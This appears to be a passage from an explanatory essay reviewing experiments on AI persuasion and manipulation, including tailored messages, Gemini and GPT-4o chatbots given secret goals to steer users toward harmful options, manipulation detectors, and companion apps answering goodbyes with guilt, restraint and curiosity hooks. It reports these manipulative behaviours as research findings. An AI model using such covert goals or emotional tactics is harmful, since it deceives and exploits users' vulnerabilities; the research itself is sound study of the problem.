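Version 3 is less certain to beat version 1. A news headline that summarises the story may give readers all they wanted, so they don't click. Version 1 describes the talk without giving away its contents, so anyone who wants the advice still has to attend. It also uses short, common words, which help. The curiosity experiments are of little use for judging version 2, which relies on Maya's interest in health care rather than on a missing answer.

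A click doesn't show that someone read on. The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) studies sustained attention in more than 600,000 reading sessions and distinguishes it from clicks. A click also doesn't show whether people were satisfied with the talk, regretted buying the course or trusted the firm afterwards. People who clicked on version 3 could be disappointed even though the firm kept its promise, because answers are often disappointing. People who clicked on version 4 would wait all evening without getting an answer.

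The firm could measure much of this if it recorded who received which version. It could ask people afterward whether the talk was worth their time, count refund requests over the next three months, and compare how many people in each group opened its later emails. These measures might well reverse the ranking by clicks, but they would not reliably expose the deception. If the speaker made up a pleasing answer on the night, Maya could go home satisfied, never regret the course, and keep trusting the firm.

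## Experiments on whether tailoring makes AI messages more persuasive

A curiosity gap is the same for every recipient, whereas version 2 of the invitation uses a fact about Maya and version 5 uses an inference about her. Experiments since 2024 offer modest support at best for the idea that such data makes messages work better, which is presumably what a firm expects when it collects the data. Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret these experiments.

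### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large set of tests, four studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts from one-line prompts, with one advert for each end of a personality trait. Participants said which advert in each pair was more effective and then filled in a personality questionnaire. Extraverts tended to choose the advert written for extraverts, and the same pattern appeared for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

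The effect weakened as the tests became stricter. In one study, participants saw several adverts, side by side or in sequence. They would pay about $33 more for the phone in the advert aimed at extraverts for each standard deviation they scored higher on extraversion. When 320 other people each saw only one iPhone advert, they still rated it better if it matched their personality, but the effect on what they would pay was no longer statistically clear.

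Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a similar pattern with political adverts and a single trait, openness to experience. People rated real Facebook adverts as more persuasive when the text suited their own level of openness. The effect was smaller for adverts that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit more or less open people, and for GPT-3's versions it just missed statistical significance. The researchers estimated that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 readers, counting readers as persuaded if their rating of the advert passed the midpoint of a five-point scale. They didn't measure votes or opinions on the issue.

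A few months later, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reported no gain from tailoring. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues while participants waited, using one to nine demographic and political facts about each person. Other participants got a message tailored to the wrong facts, or a generic message. Averaged over the issues, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, the generic ones by 6.20 and the falsely tailored ones by 3.12. Using nine facts worked no better than using one. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages did clearly worse than the generic ones, moving opinion by 7.29 points compared with 11.94.

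In these averages, the apparent effect of tailoring depends heavily on the comparison. Tailored messages averaged about 55% higher than falsely tailored ones but 22% lower than the generic message, though either gap could be due to chance. Matz and colleagues mostly compared matched messages with mismatched ones, as did Simchon and colleagues. Matz and colleagues tested tailored adverts against generic ones only in their last study, with ChatGPT writing for each of 297 people whose personality scores they already had. They present it as further evidence for tailoring. The comparison with generic messages is the one a firm needs if it can send everyone a good generic message.

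The studies also measured different outcomes. Matz and Simchon mainly asked people how persuasive a message seemed, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions on the issue. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, so ratings are a rough guide to whether people changed their minds.

Teeny and Matz warned in a letter against concluding that AI can't improve personalised persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and said they had never drawn that conclusion. They had tested one model with one prompting method, and they expected other designs might find an advantage from tailoring. One of their explanations for the result is that GPT-4 may stereotype the members of a group, so that a message written "for Democrats" puts off many Democrats.

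Another is that the best argument for one person is usually the best for everybody. If argument A moves everyone by eight points and argument B moves everyone by five, the sender should always use A, however much it knows about its audience. Tailoring helps only if B works better than A on some people and the sender can tell who they are. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers dispute how often people differ in this way, but that most scholars accept that microtargeting can persuade.

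That paper is a common source for the claim that tailoring is powerful. In its online debates, personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). But the figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a human debater with GPT-4. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) kept the writer constant and compared customised, interactive and generic messages on controversial American issues. Neither customising nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

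### Adding a profile to a conversation

The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

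The researchers personalised messages in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion, and their written reasons for it, into the prompt. They trained models on conversations labelled with such data, plus nine facts such as age and party. They also gave the same information to a reward model that chose among possible replies. On average, personalising added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, a relative gain of about 5%. The sample was large enough to show that the gain was real.

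Other changes increased persuasion much more. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive, raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, or 27%. Post-training raised it by as much as 51%. In the researchers' own most successful post-training method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This added 2.32 points for open models, from a baseline of 7.3, but only about 0.6 for commercial models. Training models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing. OpenAI's own post-training had a larger effect, with a difference of 3.50 points between two versions of GPT-4o that were released months apart and were about equal in size.

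A chatbot without a profile can still adapt to each reply, so the small figure for personalisation doesn't capture the full value of adapting to a person. The same researchers found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering the participant's objections, and some from having room to say more. The 0.43 points are therefore best read as the value of knowing things about a person in advance when the chatbot can also ask. Advance knowledge might be more useful in an email, where there is no chance to ask first, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no sign of this with static messages.

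### Adverts, donation appeals and heart rates

Newer experiments have moved from political opinions towards purchases and gifts. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone adverts for people high in openness and for people high in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and easily overwhelmed. Among the 400 participants, those high in openness rated the phone 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the openness advert, compared with 3.71 for everyone else who saw it. Matching may have caused the difference, or open people may simply like phone adverts more. The researchers did not test a generic advert, which could have helped separate these explanations.

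Their second study, with 800 people, used adverts that weren't tailored. Participants chose between complete, illustrated adverts made by people and by AI, and preferred the AI adverts 59.1% of the time. This shows that AI adverts can do well without any information about the viewer. It doesn't show that general appeals beat personal ones, because the two studies used different models and measures.

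Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (April 2026) tested all three kinds of message with small sums of real money in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. Participants read six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with the opposite traits.

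| Share of the bonus given, or rating out of 7 | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, second study (all posts) | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Rated persuasiveness, second study (AI posts only) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts raised more than the other two kinds, which raised similar amounts. The researchers reused the AI posts from the first study but replaced the human writers, so better AI writing can't explain the change. The first writers were trainee behavioural scientists writing for all sorts of readers. The second were members of the public writing for people like themselves, which may be a better way to tailor than working from a description.

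People rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, and its falsely tailored posts less persuasive than the generic ones. Caffier and colleagues got their readers' details from the readers themselves. A firm that infers such details will sometimes be wrong, so judging by these ratings, its tailored messages would be less persuasive on average than generic ones.

A more intimate kind of tailoring produced a larger effect in a much smaller study. *Sensed but Not Told*, published in November 2026, tested 24 people who wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a chatbot about opinions they held. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent changes in their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had this data.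 Across all the conversations, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards its position. Opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

It isn't clear whether the chatbot interpreted participants' signals correctly. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more statements, and that style alone might have seemed more persuasive. The researchers could have checked by giving it another person's heartbeat, but they only compared real signals with no signals. Halfway through, they told participants about the sensing, and its advantage in ratings then shrank to 0.33 points. Since the informed conversations always came second, tiredness or familiarity could also explain the drop.

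Dalmiere and colleagues' own experiment, from October 2026, suggests that a profile can't make up for a model that persuades poorly. They gave 835 people texts on ten political questions. All the AI texts used the reader's profile, yet GPT-4's moved opinion no more than a neutral text did. Texts from a small model trained on persuasive arguments were 0.30 standard deviations more effective than those from an earlier version trained only on conspiracy websites. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. The gain from imitating good arguments contrasts with the Science experiments, where imitating good conversations had not helped. How well a training method works seems to depend a good deal on the starting model and the data.

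### How AI came to beat expert persuaders

Until recently, it wasn't clear that AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between the two on average. Its literature search ended in May 2025, and only one of the seven studies had tested personalised messages.

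Later experiments with stronger models and stronger opponents produced different results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person.

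In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for that charity gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, and they might do better in person.

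The researchers traced the advantage to speed and quantity. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with how far opinions moved. That fits the Science experiments, in which each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

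The AI did this without a profile of the listener, and the training firm couldn't easily do the same. A three-sentence invitation has no room for 37 claims, so the firm would lose most of what made the AI exceptional. It would regain that with a sales chatbot that answered Maya's reply.

The effects also faded. A median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered the donation group a new bonus after about four and a half months, they found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

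### More persuasive and less accurate

In the Science experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 78% under other prompts and 62% under the more persuasive instruction to use facts and evidence. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about two points. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, but that 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

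The evidence suggests that lying does not make AI messages more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate, but it persuaded people no better. Inaccurate claims were also not associated with extra persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model producing more and more claims may run out of reliable ones. Its false claims would then be a by-product of making so many claims. In the simulated Old Bailey trials, by contrast, training rewarded the invented evidence itself.

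Recipients are unlikely to correct for inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

### Opening the message, and the tailoring nobody has tested

Nearly all these experiments paid participants for their attention, whereas the training firm first has to get Maya to open its email. AISI says it is unclear to what extent people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

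Tailoring could matter much more at that earlier stage. In an invented example, the firm emails 10,000 people, 20% open the message, and 5% of those come to the talk, for a total of 100 people. If tailoring made the text 5% more persuasive, like the profiles in the Science experiments, five more would come. If a tailored subject line raised the share who opened the email to 25%, and the extra readers were as interested as the rest, 25 more would come. An experiment that pays everyone to read can detect only the gain from more persuasive text.

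The experiments have also concentrated on personality, demographics and political views, which are the easiest data to collect by questionnaire. None of them tested the tailoring in version 2, which uses an interest that the recipient has volunteered and that bears directly on the offer. This may well work better than matching an advert to someone's extraversion, because it changes the message's content as well as its tone. Even for personality, most of the evidence concerns openness and extraversion, and how much people liked an advert.

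None of these studies varied the time of day a message arrived, so we have no estimate of what the firm gains by writing to Maya at 1 a.m. The headset experiment comes closest to testing timing because its chatbot responded to participants' state from moment to moment, but they had agreed to take part and were already talking to it.

Vulnerability has had hardly more attention. In Meguellati and colleagues' first study, anxious people who saw the advert written for them were, if anything, less inclined to buy the phone than other people who saw it (3.77 against 4.15 out of 5), though the difference could be due to chance. But a lasting tendency to worry isn't the same as fear about next month's rent, and a phone advert doesn't offer a way out of that fear. The Science researchers take their small average gain as a sign that people mostly respond alike. That is reasonable for the traits they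 recorded, but they didn't set out to recruit people in trouble, so the average is weak evidence of how such people respond.

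## Experiments that measure manipulation by AI models

A change of mind alone doesn't show how someone was persuaded. If Maya is keener to retrain after chatting with the training firm's bot, the bot may have told her something useful about jobs in health care or frightened her about the rent.

Researchers who study manipulation therefore try to measure both propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which researchers can count in transcripts. Efficacy is how much those tactics change what people believe or do, and measuring it requires human participants and a comparison group. One can be high while the other is low. A chatbot that tried to make Maya feel guilty in every reply would have a high propensity, but its efficacy would be low if she closed the window without changing her mind.

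### Tactics and outcomes in the Google DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in a study that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About a third read one-sided cards. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one option. For half of these people, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it the same kind of goal without suggesting tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

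Participants rated their views before and afterwards, and then could act on them. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their plan. In the health experiments, they could give up part of a bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement. The researchers had made up the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

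The table shows how many people switched to the side Gemini or the cards promoted, out of those who began on the opposite side. It also shows how many of all participants committed money.

| | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
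| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for the supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini changed far more minds than the cards did on finance, and somewhat more on policy. It had less effect on what people did with their money. People who talked to Gemini were also more likely to sign the petition (about 40% to 34%), but only the finance difference was statistically clear. Even the finance result is weak evidence of harm. The bonus could double, stay the same or halve, so staking it was a good bet if doubling and halving were equally likely.

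To measure propensity, the researchers counted uses of eight tactics, or "cues": appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around someone, sowing doubt about the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Another language model read every reply in the policy experiments and marked any cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the goal.

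The instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with cues, but the two versions of Gemini did about equally well at changing views on policy. Participants also rated them about equally helpful, at 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5. In health, the instructions made Gemini more persuasive, and in finance they helped it strengthen views that people already held, but the researchers didn't count cues in those two domains. Their conclusion that the frequency of cues doesn't consistently predict success is therefore based mainly on the policy experiments.

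Individual cues didn't consistently predict success either. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them in conversations where it maligned a group or sowed doubt about their surroundings. No cue was clearly associated with a difference in what people did. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

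The count of cues is uncertain. The judging model agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with ordinary human raters on only 57.3% of harder cases. Experts who reviewed a few of the harder cases agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance would predict, and with the ordinary raters no more often than chance. A noisy count makes any real link between cues and outcomes look weaker, but it can't explain why the two versions of Gemini did about equally well.

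Results for India differed clearly from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit to action on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The researchers pooled the conditions for these comparisons, so the differences don't show that Gemini itself had a different effect in each country.

### Harmful and helpful hidden goals

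In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) used their PUPPET framework to ask whether it matters what a chatbot is secretly trying to achieve. The 1,035 US and UK participants each chose an everyday question about a subject such as careers, money or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges.

In four of the six groups, the chatbot had a hidden goal. The harmful goals included making the user depend on the chatbot, extracting private details and steering the user towards sponsored products. Each had a "prosocial" counterpart, such as encouraging the user to seek support offline or pointing out cheaper options. In half the groups, the chatbot also had the participant's answers to a questionnaire on demographics, personality, values and life goals.

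Before and after the chat, participants rated a statement related to the goal from 0 to 100. With harmful goals, ratings moved in the intended direction by 9.7 points without the personal information and 10.4 with it. That difference could easily be chance, which fits the persuasion experiments, where profiles helped only modestly. With prosocial goals, ratings moved in the opposite direction, by 2.8 points without the information and 0.4 with it, though neither change was clearly different from zero.

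This doesn't necessarily mean that harmful advice is inherently more persuasive. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people already agree that they should see their friends or protect their data, so a chatbot promoting those ideas can't change their views much. They also report that chatbots with any hidden goal moved beliefs by 5.83 points, compared with 1.44 for those without one, a small effect. But the four groups with hidden goals average only about 4.2 points, so the 5.83 is hard to interpret.

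### Software that detects manipulation

Automated detectors label the manipulative parts of a conversation. Developers have trained and tested them on material such as film dialogue, courtroom transcripts and reality television. Shen and colleagues compared several earlier detection methods with the changes in belief they had recorded, and found that none tracked those changes well.

A detector could still correctly identify a tactic, such as a guilt trip, that fails to persuade anyone. But the result means that a firm or regulator can't use a detector's score to estimate how much a chatbot has influenced people.

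Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. The best, GPT-4o, reached a correlation of 0.46 with the actual change, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Some of that correlation may have come from the starting rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 can hardly go up. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14 points on average. Telling the models about the participant's personality and background made no consistent difference.

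### Choices with a right answer

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people choices in which one option was clearly best. This made harm easier to define than in studies of opinion, where a shift isn't necessarily bad for anyone. In the financial scenarios, participants helped an imaginary user choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or a clothes shop. The bad options included a product that didn't exist, one that broke the user's budget and one with a costly subscription. The emotional scenarios concerned low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work. The best option was to deal with the problem, and the others were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

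Each participant worked through three scenarios with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help. The second had a hidden goal, and its instructions offered 100 points for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best option. The third had the same goal and a list of 11 tactics, including flattery, false urgency, guilt trips and "pleasure induction", which meant telling users how happy the choice would make them.

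| Share of choices | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures, but those in the table match its statistical tests.)

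The differences in harmful switches are large for this kind of research. Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages, ranges from 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 is large. But a "harmful" switch could be from one bad option to another, so the figures don't show how many people GPT-4o persuaded to give up a good option.

The list of tactics added almost nothing. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough, which goes a little too far because the second version also had instructions to consider the user's emotions and the vulnerabilities associated with their personality. When GPT-4o had the list, it used the pleasant tactics more often. In the emotional scenarios, it used pleasure induction in 45.8% of its replies and guilt trips in 5.1%.

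Most participants thought the manipulative versions were helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those who talked to the second version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 28.9% of those who talked to the third. That difference could be due to chance, but obvious tactics may well make a chatbot's ulterior motive easier to notice.

People can notice a tactic, such as a guilt trip, and still give in to it. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), participants see 28 replies from an assistant, ten of which contain a scripted "dark pattern", a design trick that steers users. The researchers record separately whether participants spot the trick and whether they choose the option it favours.

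Sabour and colleagues report a result relevant to Maya, that unemployed people were more likely to make harmful financial choices. But the result comes from a catch-all category of only 14 people, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It is a reason to study people who have lost their jobs, but it doesn't establish that they are more likely to make such choices.

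In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) tested 120 people and found that stronger manipulative wording had larger effects, the opposite of the DeepMind policy result. They also checked for effects after a day and a week.

That result deserves less weight than DeepMind's, because Asif and colleagues scored people on their own index and reported the correlation between wording and index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. They also recruited through academic mailing lists and professional groups, whose members may not be typical.

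### What each study counts as manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, which is a version of the bypassing account. Shen and colleagues define it as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities, and treat its morality as a separate question. A chatbot that secretly steers a lonely user towards friends therefore still counts as manipulating under their definition. Sabour and colleagues also require covert influence, but they tie manipulation more closely to harm and to the manipulator's own gain.

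The last two studies in effect treat every conversation with a hidden goal as manipulative, even if the chatbot gave only good reasons. Gorin might accept that, but someone who thinks manipulation must bypass or subvert reason would not. None of the three studies compared a hidden goal with the same goal stated openly. A chatbot that admitted it was selling the overpriced fitness tracker might have been just as persuasive, so the results don't show how much difference hiding the goal made.

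Counting tactics doesn't require knowing the sender's goal, but the verdict depends on which tactics are on the list. None of DeepMind's eight cues covers withholding an answer to make someone curious, so a judge using that list would probably pass version 3 of Maya's invitation. Asif and colleagues' list includes "social proof", which means conveying that most people agree or approve. A strict judge could condemn version 3 on that basis because it cites 600 career changers, even though the survey is real. A judge whose list included withholding an answer to make someone curious would condemn it outright.

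The same lists are hard to apply to the worse invitations. Version 4 makes a false promise, but a reader can't tell that from the text. DeepMind's definition of an appeal to fear requires the sender to exaggerate a danger or make one up. Maya's rent really is a worry, so the opening line of version 5 might not count, and the 1 a.m. timing doesn't appear in the text. A test for hidden goals would at least separate version 3, which mentions the sale, from versions 4 and 5, which don't. But an outsider examining the firm's emails would have to find out the goal, which an experimenter already knows from writing the instructions.

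### Short conversations with volunteers

Akbulut, Shen and Sabour all measured effects immediately after a single session. Opinions that AI changed in the persuasion experiments had mostly reverted months later, and the effects of manipulation might fade in the same way. Fading would do little to help Maya if she had already paid $4,000. Repeated contact could also strengthen the effects as a user came to trust or depend on a chatbot. Asif and colleagues' study lasted a week, which is too short to show whether the effects fade or grow.

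As in the persuasion experiments, the participants were paid volunteers, who may have assumed that researchers wouldn't let the chatbot hurt them. Someone who gets an unexpected message outside an experiment might be more suspicious, or might be tired, busy and alone. For ethical reasons, Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness, and Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes subjects. These precautions were reasonable, but they left out some of the people and situations where manipulation could do the most damage.

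## Audits and trials of companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and some people talk to one for months. The number of active apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). Many earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer.

That interest conflicts most clearly with a user's wishes just after the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines this moment through a search of existing conversations, an audit of six apps and three experiments.

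### Goodbyes and how apps answer them

Some people say goodbye to chatbots. The researchers searched conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg" (got to go). They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app. The share was 11.8% in an earlier experiment on loneliness. It passed 50% in some of the longest conversations, though a longer conversation has more chances to contain one of the expressions.

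The researchers audited Flourish and five other widely used apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each app. Only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract calls the 1,200 farewells "real". Two of the researchers sorted the replies and agreed almost every time.

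| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Offering to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

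The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. Excluding Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, or 37.4%. The current abstract gives 37%, but an earlier version gave 43%. With Flourish included, the figure is 31%. Neither average is weighted by how many people use each app.

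Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time. Its record shows that a companion app can do without such lines, but one app isn't enough to establish that the business model is the reason. Among the other five apps, Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate, while Replika carried none and had more than twice Chai's rate.

The audit also doesn't show that any firm designed these lines. They could come from a developer's instructions, from training for engagement, or from a model's imitation of clingy characters in fiction. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a companion may be possessive because another user described it that way. According to msg global's *Manipulative Tactics of AI Chatbots*, De Freitas stresses that companies may not always realise what their chatbots are doing. On Klenk's account, a firm that didn't write such lines could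 still be manipulating its users if it kept the lines because they lengthened sessions.

### "One more thing"

The first experiment tested the lines on 1,161 people. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then sent a stock goodbye. Jessie replied with a friendly farewell or one of five lines based on the audit. A button to end the conversation appeared, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. They got a small bonus for each extra minute but didn't know about it in advance.

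| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Curiosity hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
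| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five lines kept people in the chat longer than the friendly farewell did, and the curiosity hook worked best. The paper's headline claim of a 14-fold effect refers to the number of messages people sent, and it is so large partly because people who got the friendly farewell sent hardly any. The hook added about three messages and 82 seconds.

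The hook also had an advantage over the farewell, which needed no answer, because people had to stay to hear what Jessie wanted to say. Comparing the hook with an ordinary question, such as what the participant was doing that evening, would have shown how much of the effect came from withholding something.

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a particular feeling:

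effect through curiosity = (rise in curiosity caused by the line) × (extra time per point of curiosity)

Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on how long people stayed and how many messages and words they sent. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending an angry reply and then leaving. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects.

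The second experiment, with 1,160 American adults, compared the hook with the farewell after either five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The hook worked equally well after both. It raised curiosity by 18 points out of 100 after the short conversation and 15 after the long one. Expected enjoyment stayed at about 57 with or without the hook, much as people can want something more without liking it more.

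Curiosity may explain less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Each extra point of curiosity was associated with about 0.41 more seconds, so the estimated effect through curiosity was only six or seven seconds. If the hook added about 82 seconds, as in the first experiment, most of its effect came from something this analysis didn't capture. Many people may have found it natural to answer. The link between curiosity and time is also only a correlation, because the researchers randomised only the lines, and people who had stayed on may have remembered being more curious than they were.

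### Strong effects and little resentment

De Freitas and colleagues also read 50 conversations for each of the five lines, all from participants who had written back. Three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite to Jessie. After the hook, all of them showed curiosity, with replies such as "Sure what is it?", and 4.1%, or about two people, reacted negatively. After Jessie grabbed their arm, 32.6% reacted negatively, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?"

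These percentages leave out anyone who was annoyed enough to leave without saying anything. The final experiment avoided that problem by asking all 1,137 participants the same questions. They read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, out of 100, whether they would stop using it, whether they would criticise it to others and whether the company deserved to be sued.

| Reply to the goodbye | Negative reactions in the first experiment | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it | Deserves to be sued |
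|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Okay. That's all for now" | – | 45.6 | 35.5 | 16.6 |
| Curiosity hook | 4.1% | 43.0 | 35.6 | 17.2 |
| Premature exit | 6.4% | 47.9 | 39.2 | 16.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 10.9% | 60.2 | 52.0 | 20.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 20.8% | 70.0 | 62.1 | 31.0 |
| Restraint | 32.6% | 73.8 | 67.3 | 37.4 |

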